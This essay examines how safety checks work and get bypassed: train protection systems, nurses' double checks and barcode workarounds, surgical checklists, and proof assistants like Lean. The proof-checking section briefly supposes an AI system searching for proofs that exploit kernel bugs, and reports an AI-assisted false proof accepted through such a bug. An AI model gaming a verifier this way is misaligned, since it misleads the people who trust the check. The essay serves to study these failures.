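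TPWS holds the brakes on for about a minute, and then the driver can reset it. The rules require the driver to call the signaller before moving, but some drivers have reset the system and carried on past the red signal, apparently thinking they had only been slow to cancel an AWS horn. In these cases the automatic stop worked only as a warning, which the driver misread.

The crew of a steam-hauled excursion train used a more deliberate workaround at Wootton Bassett in Wiltshire in March 2015. They had failed to cancel an AWS horn in time, and the brakes had begun to come on. To avoid stopping, they turned a valve that isolated AWS and also disabled TPWS. The train then passed a red signal and stopped across a junction that another train had gone through less than a minute earlier. Nobody was hurt.

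The crew had turned off the strong check to stop a nuisance from the weak one. This is an argument against controlling both with a single switch, and for taking a train out of service when its protection is off, as should have happened at Southall.

### Chatsworth and positive train control

American railways went through a similar sequence later. On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the engineer (driver) had missed the signal because he was sending text messages, the last one 22 seconds before the collision. Metrolink already banned the use of phones while driving. The NTSB named as a contributing cause the lack of positive train control, which would have stopped the train short of the signal.

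Positive train control (PTC) is the American counterpart of ATP. On most freight lines, a computer on the locomotive locates the train using satellite positioning and a stored track map, and receives signal settings and speed limits by radio. It calculates the distance the train needs to stop, warns the engineer as the train nears the limit, and brakes if the engineer doesn't. Acknowledging the warning without braking does not cancel the stop.

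The NTSB had recommended such systems for decades. Congress required one about a month after Chatsworth, in the Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008, on main lines that carry passengers or certain poisonous materials. The original deadline was the end of 2015, but railways needed new radio frequencies, thousands of antennas and equipment that worked on one another's trains, so Congress extended it. The railways finished at the end of December 2020, on about 57,500 miles of route, which is well under half of the American network.

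The law lists four things that PTC must prevent: collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering a work zone without permission, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. PTC does not protect against a car on a level crossing, a person on the track, a broken rail or a failed wheel bearing. It also cannot prevent every collision between trains. When a train has permission to enter, at low speed, a stretch of track that another train may occupy, PTC can usually hold it to about 20 mph, but the engineer still has to see the other train and stop.

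Automatic braking can still fail to stop a train in time if the rails provide less grip than the system's calculations assume. At Talerddig in Wales in October 2024, a train slid past the place where it should have waited and hit an oncoming train, killing one passenger. The line had modern automatic protection. The driver had braked, and an emergency brake demand followed, but the wheels slid on slippery rails.

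### What a saved life should cost

British ministers first accepted automatic train protection (ATP) for the whole network after an inquiry into the 1988 Clapham Junction crash, which killed 35 people. Faulty wiring caused that crash, and ATP could not have prevented it. In 1994 British Rail calculated that ATP would cost about £14 million for each death prevented, and the national plan lapsed.

According to a July written answer in Hansard (2002), safety officials assessing TPWS valued preventing a death at £2.65 million in 1997–98 prices. This was roughly equal to the £3.46 million the industry was using in 2002 for accidents with several deaths or risks close to intolerable. The price years differ from British Rail's, but ATP cost around five times the official value per death prevented. On these figures, the same money spent elsewhere would have saved several times as many people.

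TPWS further weakened the case for ATP. If TPWS costs 20% as much as ATP and removes 80% of the risk that ATP would remove, its cost per death prevented is a quarter of ATP's, or £3.5 million. But a railway that later added ATP at full price would get only the remaining 20% of the benefit, at £70 million per death prevented.

Uff and Cullen's joint inquiry after the two crashes called for full protection anyway. It endorsed TPWS, as the government noted in Hansard (2001). Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain* reported that the inquiry also wanted regulations requiring full protection by 2008 on every route where trains exceed 160 km/h (100 mph). TPWS is weakest on those routes. The inquiry favoured the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), a standard that includes automatic protection, with TPWS+ on fast lines in the meantime.

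Its supporters had serious arguments. An average cost per death is a poor guide to accidents that are rare but kill many people. If a crash that kills 30 people is likely once in 25 years, the expected loss is 1.2 deaths a year, but there is a 67% chance that a given decade will pass without one, and protection will then appear to have saved nobody. Riddington, Beck and Cowie (2004) identified two difficulties in such calculations, the values that go into them and the way analysts present uncertain outcomes. Their paper, *Evaluating train protection systems*, grew out of work for the joint inquiry and also discussed why the value of a life might vary between kinds of incident. Passengers can do nothing to protect themselves from a driver's error. British law also sets a stricter test than breaking even, because it expects a railway to pay for safety measures unless the cost is grossly disproportionate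 to the benefit.

Opponents replied that if the cost of the equipment raised fares, or the equipment reduced the number of trains, some people would drive instead, which is more dangerous. *Train Protection*, an independent economic review published by the Health and Safety Executive, considered capacity and these shifts between kinds of transport. It concluded that the joint inquiry's timetable was not appropriate, but it also found many weaknesses in the industry's own analysis, in which important quantities were seriously too high or too low.

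In the United States, costs exceeded benefits by a wider margin, but Congress acted anyway. The Federal Railroad Administration estimated in 2010 that PTC would cost about 20 times the value of its safety benefits. The accidents that the NTSB says PTC could have prevented killed about 300 people in 50 years, or six a year. Spending $10 billion over 20 years to prevent 120 deaths works out at more than $80 million per death. This crude figure leaves out the injuries and damage avoided, but the official value of a life at the time was about $6 million.

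The cost-benefit argument seems right that rushing to replace TPWS would have added little benefit, since TPWS already provided most of what was available at a fraction of the cost. The argument is much less persuasive against fitting full protection when signals are due for renewal anyway, because the extra cost is then smaller and the railway may also gain capacity.

Britain has more or less taken that course. ORR says all 28 of the inquiries' recommendations on train protection have been "closed or addressed", but the fast main lines did not get full protection by 2008. Network Rail, Railtrack's successor, is still installing the European system on the southern end of the East Coast Main Line. In 2025 it removed the lineside signals from the Northern City Line, a short commuter route into London. Drivers there now follow instructions on a screen in the cab, and the train brakes automatically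 if they don't.

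## Hospital safeguards: the second nurse, the barcode scanner and the surgical checklist

No device stops a nurse from injecting the wrong drug the way automatic brakes can stop a train after its driver misses a red signal. A pharmacist or nurse may notice that a doctor has prescribed the wrong dose before the patient gets it, but no one checks the drug after the nurse who gives it. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) describes errors at this stage as the ones hospitals are least likely to intercept. Many hospitals therefore use a second nurse, a barcode scanner or both to check the drug just before the patient gets it. Surgical teams go through a checklist aloud at each operation.

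### What a second nurse has to do

In an independent double check, one nurse prepares the drug. A second nurse goes back to the doctor's order, works out the dose and confirms who the patient is before comparing the results with what the first nurse prepared. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* that the first nurse should not share results or expectations beforehand.

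Suppose a doctor orders 6 milligrams of a drug that comes as a solution of 10 milligrams per millilitre. The right volume is 0.6 millilitres, but the first nurse misplaces the decimal point and draws up 6. A second nurse who calculates the volume from the order gets 0.6 and sees the error. But if the first nurse holds out the syringe and says "6 millilitres, all right?", the second nurse can see 6 millilitres in it and agree without doing the calculation. Researchers call this a primed check.

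Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) found in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* that nearly all double checks at an Australian children's hospital were primed. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked compared the observers' notes with the patients' records. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed one for 93.5% of these, but only 36 of the checks, about 1%, were independent.

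Errors were about as common whether or not nurses completed the required check. Only 231 of the doses lacked a complete check, so this estimate is imprecise, and the odds of an error could have been anywhere from 35% lower to 21% higher with a check. The study also included too few independent checks to show whether they work. But it does show that a hospital can require double checks and have almost everyone comply, yet still get hardly any independent ones. The checks were also time-consuming, at an average of 6.4 minutes each.

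Nurses did better with checks they chose to make. Where policy left the decision to them, they asked for a double check 26% of the time, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. A nurse who asks for help may have a particular doubt, which gives the colleague something to look for. Careful nurses may also ask more often.

### Whether double checks prevent errors

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies of double checking, but only three were of good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and one reported only how often nurses did the checks.

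The study without a significant link was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, in which researchers planted errors. A wrong dose got past 91% of nurses in the single-check group and 67% in the double-check group. A wrong drug got past 46% in the single-check group and none in the double-check group. The experiment was too small to establish these large differences firmly. The groups also handled different drugs, and the double-check group was giving insulin, with which nurses may take more care. Independent checks caught the planted errors more often than primed checks did.

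The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, replied to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. ISMP wants hospitals to keep double checks but use them selectively. This seems sensible, since nurses who make fewer checks have more time to do each one independently.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, does not clearly show that double-checking reduces errors. Units that double-checked only the preparation of high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units with no double checks, which should have done worst if double-checking explained the difference, did not report significantly more errors than units that double-checked every drug. Some units may just notice or report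 more of their errors.

### Why nurses share or skip the check

Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of why nurses do or don't follow the rules on double checks. Interruptions, crowded drug rooms and heavy workloads make the checks harder to do, and often no second nurse is free. Junior nurses hesitate to ask senior colleagues, partly for fear of seeming to question their expertise. At one British children's hospital, nurses followed the rules at least 90% of the time for 11 of 15 steps. But they independently checked fewer than a third of dose calculations, the step where a second check is least useful if the checker already knows the first nurse's answer.

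Efforts to improve double-checking have had mixed results. A Malaysian neonatal unit tried lectures, posters, feedback and a new written procedure. Afterwards, the share of dose calculations that a second nurse checked fell from 79% to 5%, apparently because colleagues were busy and nurses did not like to interrupt them. An American radiology service had more success when it added a check of infusion pumps to staff's existing pause before each procedure, along with reminders and regular feedback. The share of pumps with a second check rose from zero to 90%, and staff caught four programming errors. Most such studies record whether a second person checked, which is weak evidence that the check was independent.

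Nurses tend to trust the double-check. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) surveyed 274 nurses in Switzerland, and 92% thought the added safety justified the resources. About 95% said they realise when they are being inattentive, which fits poorly with the evidence on how tired people judge themselves. Only 15% admitted sometimes relying too much on the second person, but 30% said that some of their colleagues did. These answers suggest that people can become less careful when a colleague is checking, as they can when a machine is.

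In a simulation called *Opioid Room of Horrors*, only 60% of hospital staff noticed that the name on a patient's wristband differed from the name in the electronic record. A barcode scanner can check for this mismatch every time, provided someone scans the wristband.

### How the scanner works

A nurse using a barcode system scans the patient's wristband to pull up the patient's current orders, then scans the drug's package. The software compares the drug, and in many systems the dose and time, with those orders and shows an alert if something does not match. A colleague's confidence or seniority does not affect this comparison, as it can affect a second nurse's check.

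But the software compares codes, so it can't detect that a doctor ordered the wrong drug, or that a tablet fell on the floor after the nurse scanned its package. In the terms used earlier, it is better at catching slips than mistakes.

Poon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, observed 14,041 doses at an American teaching hospital that was introducing scanners and electronic drug records. Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning*, did a similar study on six wards of a Rotterdam hospital that also introduced a machine to pack single doses. The figures below exclude drugs given too early or too late.

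| | Without scanners | With scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, Poon and colleagues | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Potentially harmful errors, Poon and colleagues | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Error rate, Jessurun and colleagues | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Potentially harmful errors, Jessurun and colleagues | 3.0% | 0.3% |

Neither hospital assigned wards to the new system at random, so other changes may have contributed. The scanner can't account for all of the improvement in Rotterdam, where nurses scanned only 13.6% of wristbands and 55.9% of drugs, and the software did not check the number of tablets. The packing machine may have prevented many of the errors by supplying the right doses.

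According to *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, four systematic reviews suggest that barcode scanners may reduce errors in drug, dose, patient and route but have little effect on timing errors. Results differ widely between hospitals, perhaps because staff use the equipment differently.

### Scanning a wristband that is not on the patient

A workaround is a way of doing a task that bypasses a safeguard. Koppel and colleagues studied scanners at five American hospitals by shadowing nurses, interviewing staff, attending meetings and analysing computer logs. They identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes.

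In one workaround, nurses copied patients' wristband barcodes and attached the copies to doorframes, carts or rings on their belts. Scanning a copy checks the drug against that patient's order, but doesn't verify that the patient is the one in the bed. The record then shows a successful check even if the nurse is with a different patient, whereas an omitted scan would leave a gap in the record.

Many of the causes had little to do with carelessness. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries ran down, and some drugs had no barcode. Some computer carts did not fit into patients' rooms, so nurses took the scanner inside and couldn't see the alarm on the screen in the corridor. Sometimes the pharmacy sent two 20-milligram tablets but the scanner would accept only one 40-milligram tablet, so the nurse had to override the system to give the correct dose.

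Hospital staff still work around barcode scanning. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology* (Laakkonen, Kvarnström and colleagues, 2026), pharmacists at a Finnish children's hospital described scanning barcodes that staff had cut from cardboard boxes, because the ampoules inside had none. Others scanned all the ingredients in one room, then prepared the drug from memory in another. A Norwegian study described in Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) found that staff departed from scanning policy in more than half of its observations.

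*Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) reports workarounds in 66% of 5,793 doses observed in Dutch hospitals. The odds of an error were about three times as high when nurses used a workaround. Workarounds probably cause some of these errors, but a chaotic shift can also lead to both workarounds and errors. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* reports a slightly lower rate of 62.7% for the same number of doses. In that paper, the odds of a workaround were 3.6 times as high between 6 p.m. and 10 p.m. as in the morning.

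### Alert fatigue

People who see many irrelevant alerts tend to respond less to all of them, which is known as alert fatigue. In one month at four of the hospitals Koppel and colleagues studied, nurses overrode the scanning system for 10.3% of the doses they recorded. This figure doesn't measure how often nurses overrode alerts, and it includes doses whose barcodes they couldn't scan.

Doctors who order drugs by computer override a large share of the alerts they see. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of earlier studies, found override rates between 49% and 96%.

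Doctors may override many alerts even when they read them. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians overrode 53% of alerts, and reviewers judged about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate. They judged 92% of overrides appropriate for patient allergy alerts, but only 12% for warnings about patients with poor kidney function.

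When most alerts are false alarms, careful and careless doctors also have similar override rates. If 5 alerts in 100 matter, a doctor who reads every alert and judges perfectly will override 95. One who dismisses all 100 without reading them will miss every real danger, but their override rate will be only five percentage points higher. Because dismissing an alert is nearly always right, doctors can start doing it out of habit, like train drivers cancelling a warning horn.

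Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. Removing useless alerts should therefore help more than telling people to take each one seriously.

### The death of Charlene Murphey

In December 2017, Charlene Murphey, aged 75, was recovering from a brain bleed at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. She was anxious about a scan, so a doctor ordered the sedative midazolam under its brand name, Versed. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse, went to fetch it from a computerised drug cabinet and typed "VE". Nothing suitable appeared, because the cabinet was searching for generic names. Vaught used the override function, which gave access to more drugs, and typed "VE" again. She chose the first result, vecuronium, which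 paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing.

Vaught, who was talking to a trainee at the time, missed several more signs. Versed is a liquid, but vecuronium is a powder that has to be mixed with liquid. The cap on the vial carried a warning that it contained a paralysing agent. Vaught read the mixing instructions without noticing the name, injected the drug and left. The imaging area had no barcode reader, which could have shown that nobody had ordered vecuronium for this patient. Murphey stopped breathing, and died the next day.

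Vaught admitted the error at once. Prosecutors charged her with reckless homicide in 2019, and in March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, a lesser charge, and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

The prosecution treated the override as reckless and pointed to all the warnings that followed. Vaught told the state nursing board that nurses at Vanderbilt used overrides every day, partly because a new records system was causing delays. Brett Kelman, who covered the case for Kaiser Health News, reported that Murphey's care alone had involved at least 20 overrides in three days. Vanderbilt had not told regulators about the fatal error, and they learned of it from an anonymous tip. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital. Nursing organisations warned that criminal cases would make people afraid to report their errors.

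Routine overrides explain Vaught's first error much better than her later ones. A nurse who needs an override to do ordinary work is not unusually reckless for using one, but the hospital's routines are harder to blame when a nurse doesn't read the name on a vial. Even if Vaught deserved punishment, convicting her did not change a cabinet that listed a paralysing drug after a user typed two letters. The ISMP has urged hospitals to require at least five letters in such searches, which would keep vecuronium out of the results for a distracted nurse who typed "VERSE".

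### A checklist for surgical teams

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, makes sure the patient has had any antibiotics needed, and counts the sponges and needles. Team members also introduce themselves by name, partly to make it easier for junior members to speak up.

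*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared about 3,700 operations before the checklist with about 4,000 after it, in eight hospitals from Seattle to rural Tanzania. The death rate nearly halved. Many health systems adopted the checklist, and Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it.

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. It found no significant change in deaths or complications.

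Neither study had a control group. Haugen and colleagues (2015) ran a randomised trial, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, in which five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals began using the checklist in random order.

| | Deaths without checklist | Deaths with checklist | Complications without checklist | Complications with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
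| Haynes and colleagues | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Haugen and colleagues | 1.6% | 1.0% | 19.9% | 11.5% |

In the Norwegian trial, the fall in complications was statistically significant but the fall in deaths was not.

### Why Ontario saw no clear benefit

In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the checklist had probably failed because teams were not really using it. The hospitals had reported almost perfect compliance, but a team can tick every box without stopping to talk. Pickering and colleagues (2013) watched 294 operations in British hospitals and found that teams attempted the pause before the first cut in 87% of them, but the final pause in only 9%. At the earlier pause, they shared all the required information only 55% of the time. The hospitals in the 2009 study had volunteered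 and trained their staff, whereas many in Ontario were responding to a government requirement.

Low statistical power is a weaker explanation. The Ontario results are compatible with odds of death between 20% lower and 3% higher after the checklist. A 20% reduction would prevent about 14 deaths in every 10,000 operations, a worthwhile benefit. But the results rule out anything close to the halving that Haynes and colleagues found, at least for the way Ontario's hospitals used the checklist and for their patients, many of whom had low-risk operations.

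The 2009 study may also have overstated the benefit. Surgery was becoming safer for other reasons, and staff may have taken more care because researchers were recording their results. The share of patients who received all six safety measures the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%, which seems a small change to explain a fall in deaths of half. Better teamwork could explain some of the remaining fall, but the study did not establish that.

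A later study by Haynes and colleagues, *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017), compared hospitals over the same years, which helps to separate the checklist's effect from a general trend. The death rate after inpatient surgery fell from 3.4% to 2.8% in 14 South Carolina hospitals that completed a checklist programme, while it went from 3.5% to 3.7% in the state's other hospitals. But hospitals that volunteer for such a programme and finish it may be improving in other ways too.

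The Norwegian trial is the best evidence of the three because the specialties began using the checklist in random order, but with only five specialties it is still a small experiment. Together, the studies suggest that the checklist can reduce complications when a team uses it properly, and that ordering hospitals to use it achieves much less.

### Which check depends least on diligence

Of the three safeguards, the barcode scanner depends least on the user's diligence. A second nurse has to redo the work without being swayed by a colleague's answer, and a surgical team has to stop and listen even when the last hundred checklists turned up nothing. The scanner makes the same comparison whether the nurse is tired or alert. But the nurse still has to scan the wristband on the patient and respond to any warning, so the scanner's advantage depends on how easy the hospital makes this. Readable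 wristbands, barcodes on every ampoule and carts that fit through the door may do more for safety than another reminder to scan.

At the hospital that Poon and colleagues studied, staff had made errors in 6.1% of the orders they copied into the drug record. The new electronic system also took over this copying, which eliminated these errors without relying on staff to be careful at the bedside.

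## Mathematicians and proof-checking software

Mathematicians can reread a published proof for years, far longer than the few minutes a nurse has to check a drug, but errors can still stay in print for decades. This happened to Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2002. In a 2014 essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, where he was a professor, he described two errors in his papers and explained why others had not caught them sooner.

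### Two errors in published papers

In 1989, Voevodsky and Michael Kapranov published a proof connecting two classes of mathematical objects. In October 1998, Carlos Simpson released a paper with a counterexample, which implied that their main result was false. Simpson could not identify the faulty step in their proof, so the mistake could equally have been in his counterexample. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky remained sure of the result until the autumn of 2013.

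Other mathematicians stopped using the result, but nobody challenged Voevodsky and Kapranov about it. Voevodsky blamed this partly on mathematicians relying on reputation, since both men were well known by then. Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be* reports that he eventually added a warning to his publication list that Simpson had shown the main theorem to be false.

The other error was in a paper that Voevodsky wrote in 1992–93. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their research without noticing that the proof of a key lemma (a smaller result that the main ones depend on) was wrong. Voevodsky discovered the error only in 1999–2000, when he gave a series of lectures and the mathematician Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky could not save the lemma, but he proved a weaker one that was enough for all the original's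 applications, and published the correction in 2006.

Few readers are as thorough as Deligne. Voevodsky wrote that a technical argument "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check, comes from a trusted author and looks like arguments known to be correct. Each reader of a famous paper can reasonably assume that earlier readers have checked it, but if all of them assume this, a hundred readers may catch no more errors than one would.

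Nautilus points out that two errors in about 60 papers is not a bad record. But Voevodsky was also working on a new theory whose proofs would be much longer and harder to read. He asked who would catch his errors there if those in simpler arguments had taken years to find. In *Univalent Foundations*, he estimated that a mathematician's work is 5% creative insight and 95% self-verification, and said that more original ideas need more checking. He decided that the only long-term solution was to have computers check his reasoning.

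He began looking for a suitable program around 2000, when he still believed the 1989 result, so the faulty lemma must have influenced him before the counterexample did. None of the programs he found suited his kind of mathematics, so he spent years developing new foundations for one that would. By 2014 he was using a proof assistant in his own work, and he wrote, "I can just trust the computer."

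### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof down to the axioms of mathematics and the rules of logic. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while working at Microsoft. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Lean's shared library, mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite.

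A person using Lean first writes a formal statement of the theorem in Lean's own language, then writes a proof as a series of steps. Lean can fill in routine steps automatically, and it expands the whole proof into a chain of very small steps. A small program called the kernel then checks that each small step follows from the rules. The kernel should reject any bad step, whether it comes from the user or another part of Lean, so only the kernel has to be trustworthy.

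De Moura introduces Lean with a proof that the square of an odd number is odd. By definition, a natural number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some natural number k. The formal statement is that for every n, if n is odd, then n × n is odd. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose n is odd, so n = 2k + 1 for some k.
2. Multiplying out gives n × n = 4k² + 4k + 1.
3. This equals 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.
4. So n × n = 2m + 1, where m = 2k² + 2k, which makes n × n odd by definition.

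The kernel checks that steps 1 and 4 use the definition correctly and that steps 2 and 3 follow from the laws of arithmetic. Suppose the author had written m = 2k² + k by mistake. A reader who tested the proof with n = 1 would miss the error, because k is then 0 and both versions of m equal 0. But the kernel would reject the proof, because 2(2k² + k) + 1 is 4k² + 2k + 1, which doesn't match step 2.

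The kernel applies the same rules to every step, so its checking doesn't get worse over a long proof as a tired reader's might. The result also doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so a kernel would have rejected the proof of Voevodsky's lemma however much readers trusted him.

Well-known mathematicians have used Lean because they did not fully trust themselves. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs. A team led by Johan Commelin verified it with only minor corrections, according to slides from Lean (2026).

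### Bugs in the kernel

A kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture predicts that if you keep halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof because of a bug. So did nanoda, a checker written separately by another programmer. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

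Paulson (2026), who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that a second checker adds much. He knows of no case where an independent checker caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted. De Moura still recommends using a second checker, because the false proof relied on two unrelated bugs, and nanoda's developers had already fixed the one in nanoda in a newer version.

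The independence of the two checkers protects most against accidental errors, since an honest error is very unlikely to trigger a bug in both. It protects less against a person or an AI system searching for a proof that exploits both bugs. A third checker, lean4lean, did not help here because it had copied the relevant part of the kernel's design, including the bug.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional checkers that now come with Lean. Under the supervision of the computer scientist Joachim Breitner, Anthropic's Claude models wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved that it is consistent. Lean's original kernel checked that proof, so con-leche is not completely independent of it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians used con-leche in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner had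 not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

### The classification of finite simple groups

Until recently, translating a long proof into a form a kernel could check took far too much work for most mathematicians. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour, according to Hales. In 2026, AI systems began doing the translation in days or weeks.

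In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups are built from simple groups, somewhat as whole numbers are built from primes. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

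About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which covers roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. No researcher can personally verify every result in mathematics, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the "trust bottleneck", and this proof is an extreme case. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Lean's kernel checked every logical step, according to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues.

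Most of the errors this exposed in the published arguments were minor, such as typos, wrong entries in tables and missing hypotheses (conditions a theorem needs but its author left out). But Axiom also had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, about one for every 440 pages.

The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps show that the list is complete. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the 1986 proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Axiom proved it another way, so the classification was correct even though its published proof had relied on a false assertion for 40 years.

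Axiom may not have found every error in the original articles, because the kernel checks only the new proof. An AI agent that reaches a result by a different route can bypass a faulty argument without anyone noticing. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compares parts of an AI-generated Lean proof with the papers behind it. The final theorem was the right one, but some intermediate results differed from those in the papers.

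Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof OpenAI released for its result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. They warn that a checked translation may therefore offer no confidence in the written proof, though the Lean proof still establishes its own formal theorem. A mathematician who studies the written proof to learn why the result holds can't assume that Lean has checked that explanation.

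### Checking the statement and the definitions

A proof checker's kernel can't detect that a formal statement is not the theorem its author had in mind, just as a barcode scanner can't detect that a doctor ordered the wrong drug. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's version makes the same claim about all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

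Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this error, because a false statement has no valid proof. An error that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone required a, b and c to be greater than 0 and less than 1. No natural numbers meet both conditions, so the statement would be trivially true. The kernel would accept a very short proof, but we would learn nothing from it about Fermat's theorem.

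The definitions can also be wrong. The formal statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those for the sporadic groups, according to Xena. By mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully. He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

That evidence rules out some errors better than others. The classification asserts that every finite simple group is on the list. If a faulty definition left out a sporadic group, the theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But if a definition let in too many groups, the theorem would be weaker and the kernel would still accept the proof. People therefore need to check especially carefully for definitions that are too broad.

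Checking definitions is still far less work than checking the whole proof. At one minute per line, a person could read the 5,600 lines in about 93 hours. Reading all 43.1 million lines at that pace would take about 360 years of full-time work. Authors can make checking easier by separating the statement from the proof. *The Herzog–Schönheim Conjecture for Solvable Groups* (2026), for example, comes with a file that contains only the theorem's statement and the few definitions it needs beyond mathlib.

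Readers also have to check that the Lean code states the right theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 results with code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the code covered only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. A reader who took the presence of Lean code as proof of the main theorem would show automation bias, even if the kernel had made no error.

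Voevodsky had less reason to worry about this when he trusted the computer, because he was checking his own constructions and knew what he meant them to be. When an AI system writes both the statement and the proof, a person has to check afterwards that the statement matches what was intended.

### Understanding a checked proof

A proof can also be correct without anyone understanding it. Commelin's team verified and simplified Scholze's proof without fully understanding it, according to the slides from Lean. Scholze himself understood the original argument, and he called Lean an assistant "in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is".

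Very large AI-written proofs can be difficult even to recheck. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines long. His computer ran out of memory, so he told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. He then compiled it on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, as he recounts on Xena.

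How well people need to understand a proof depends on what they want from it. Someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can rely on the kernel, once people have checked the statement and definitions. A mathematician who wants to adapt the method to another problem needs to know why it works, which the kernel's check doesn't show.

### AI reviewers and planted errors

Proof-checking software can't check most research, because no set of axioms determines whether a psychology experiment measured what it was supposed to. Researchers can ask an AI system to review such a paper, but it may miss errors or report ones that aren't there.

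*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems on ten psychology papers, each with ten planted errors. The first set of errors was too easy for the systems, so Litvak made them subtler, partly by deleting important information. The systems, which included general-purpose models and two commercial review tools, caught between 30 and 71 of the 100 errors. Litvak ran them between March and June 2026, and newer models may do better.

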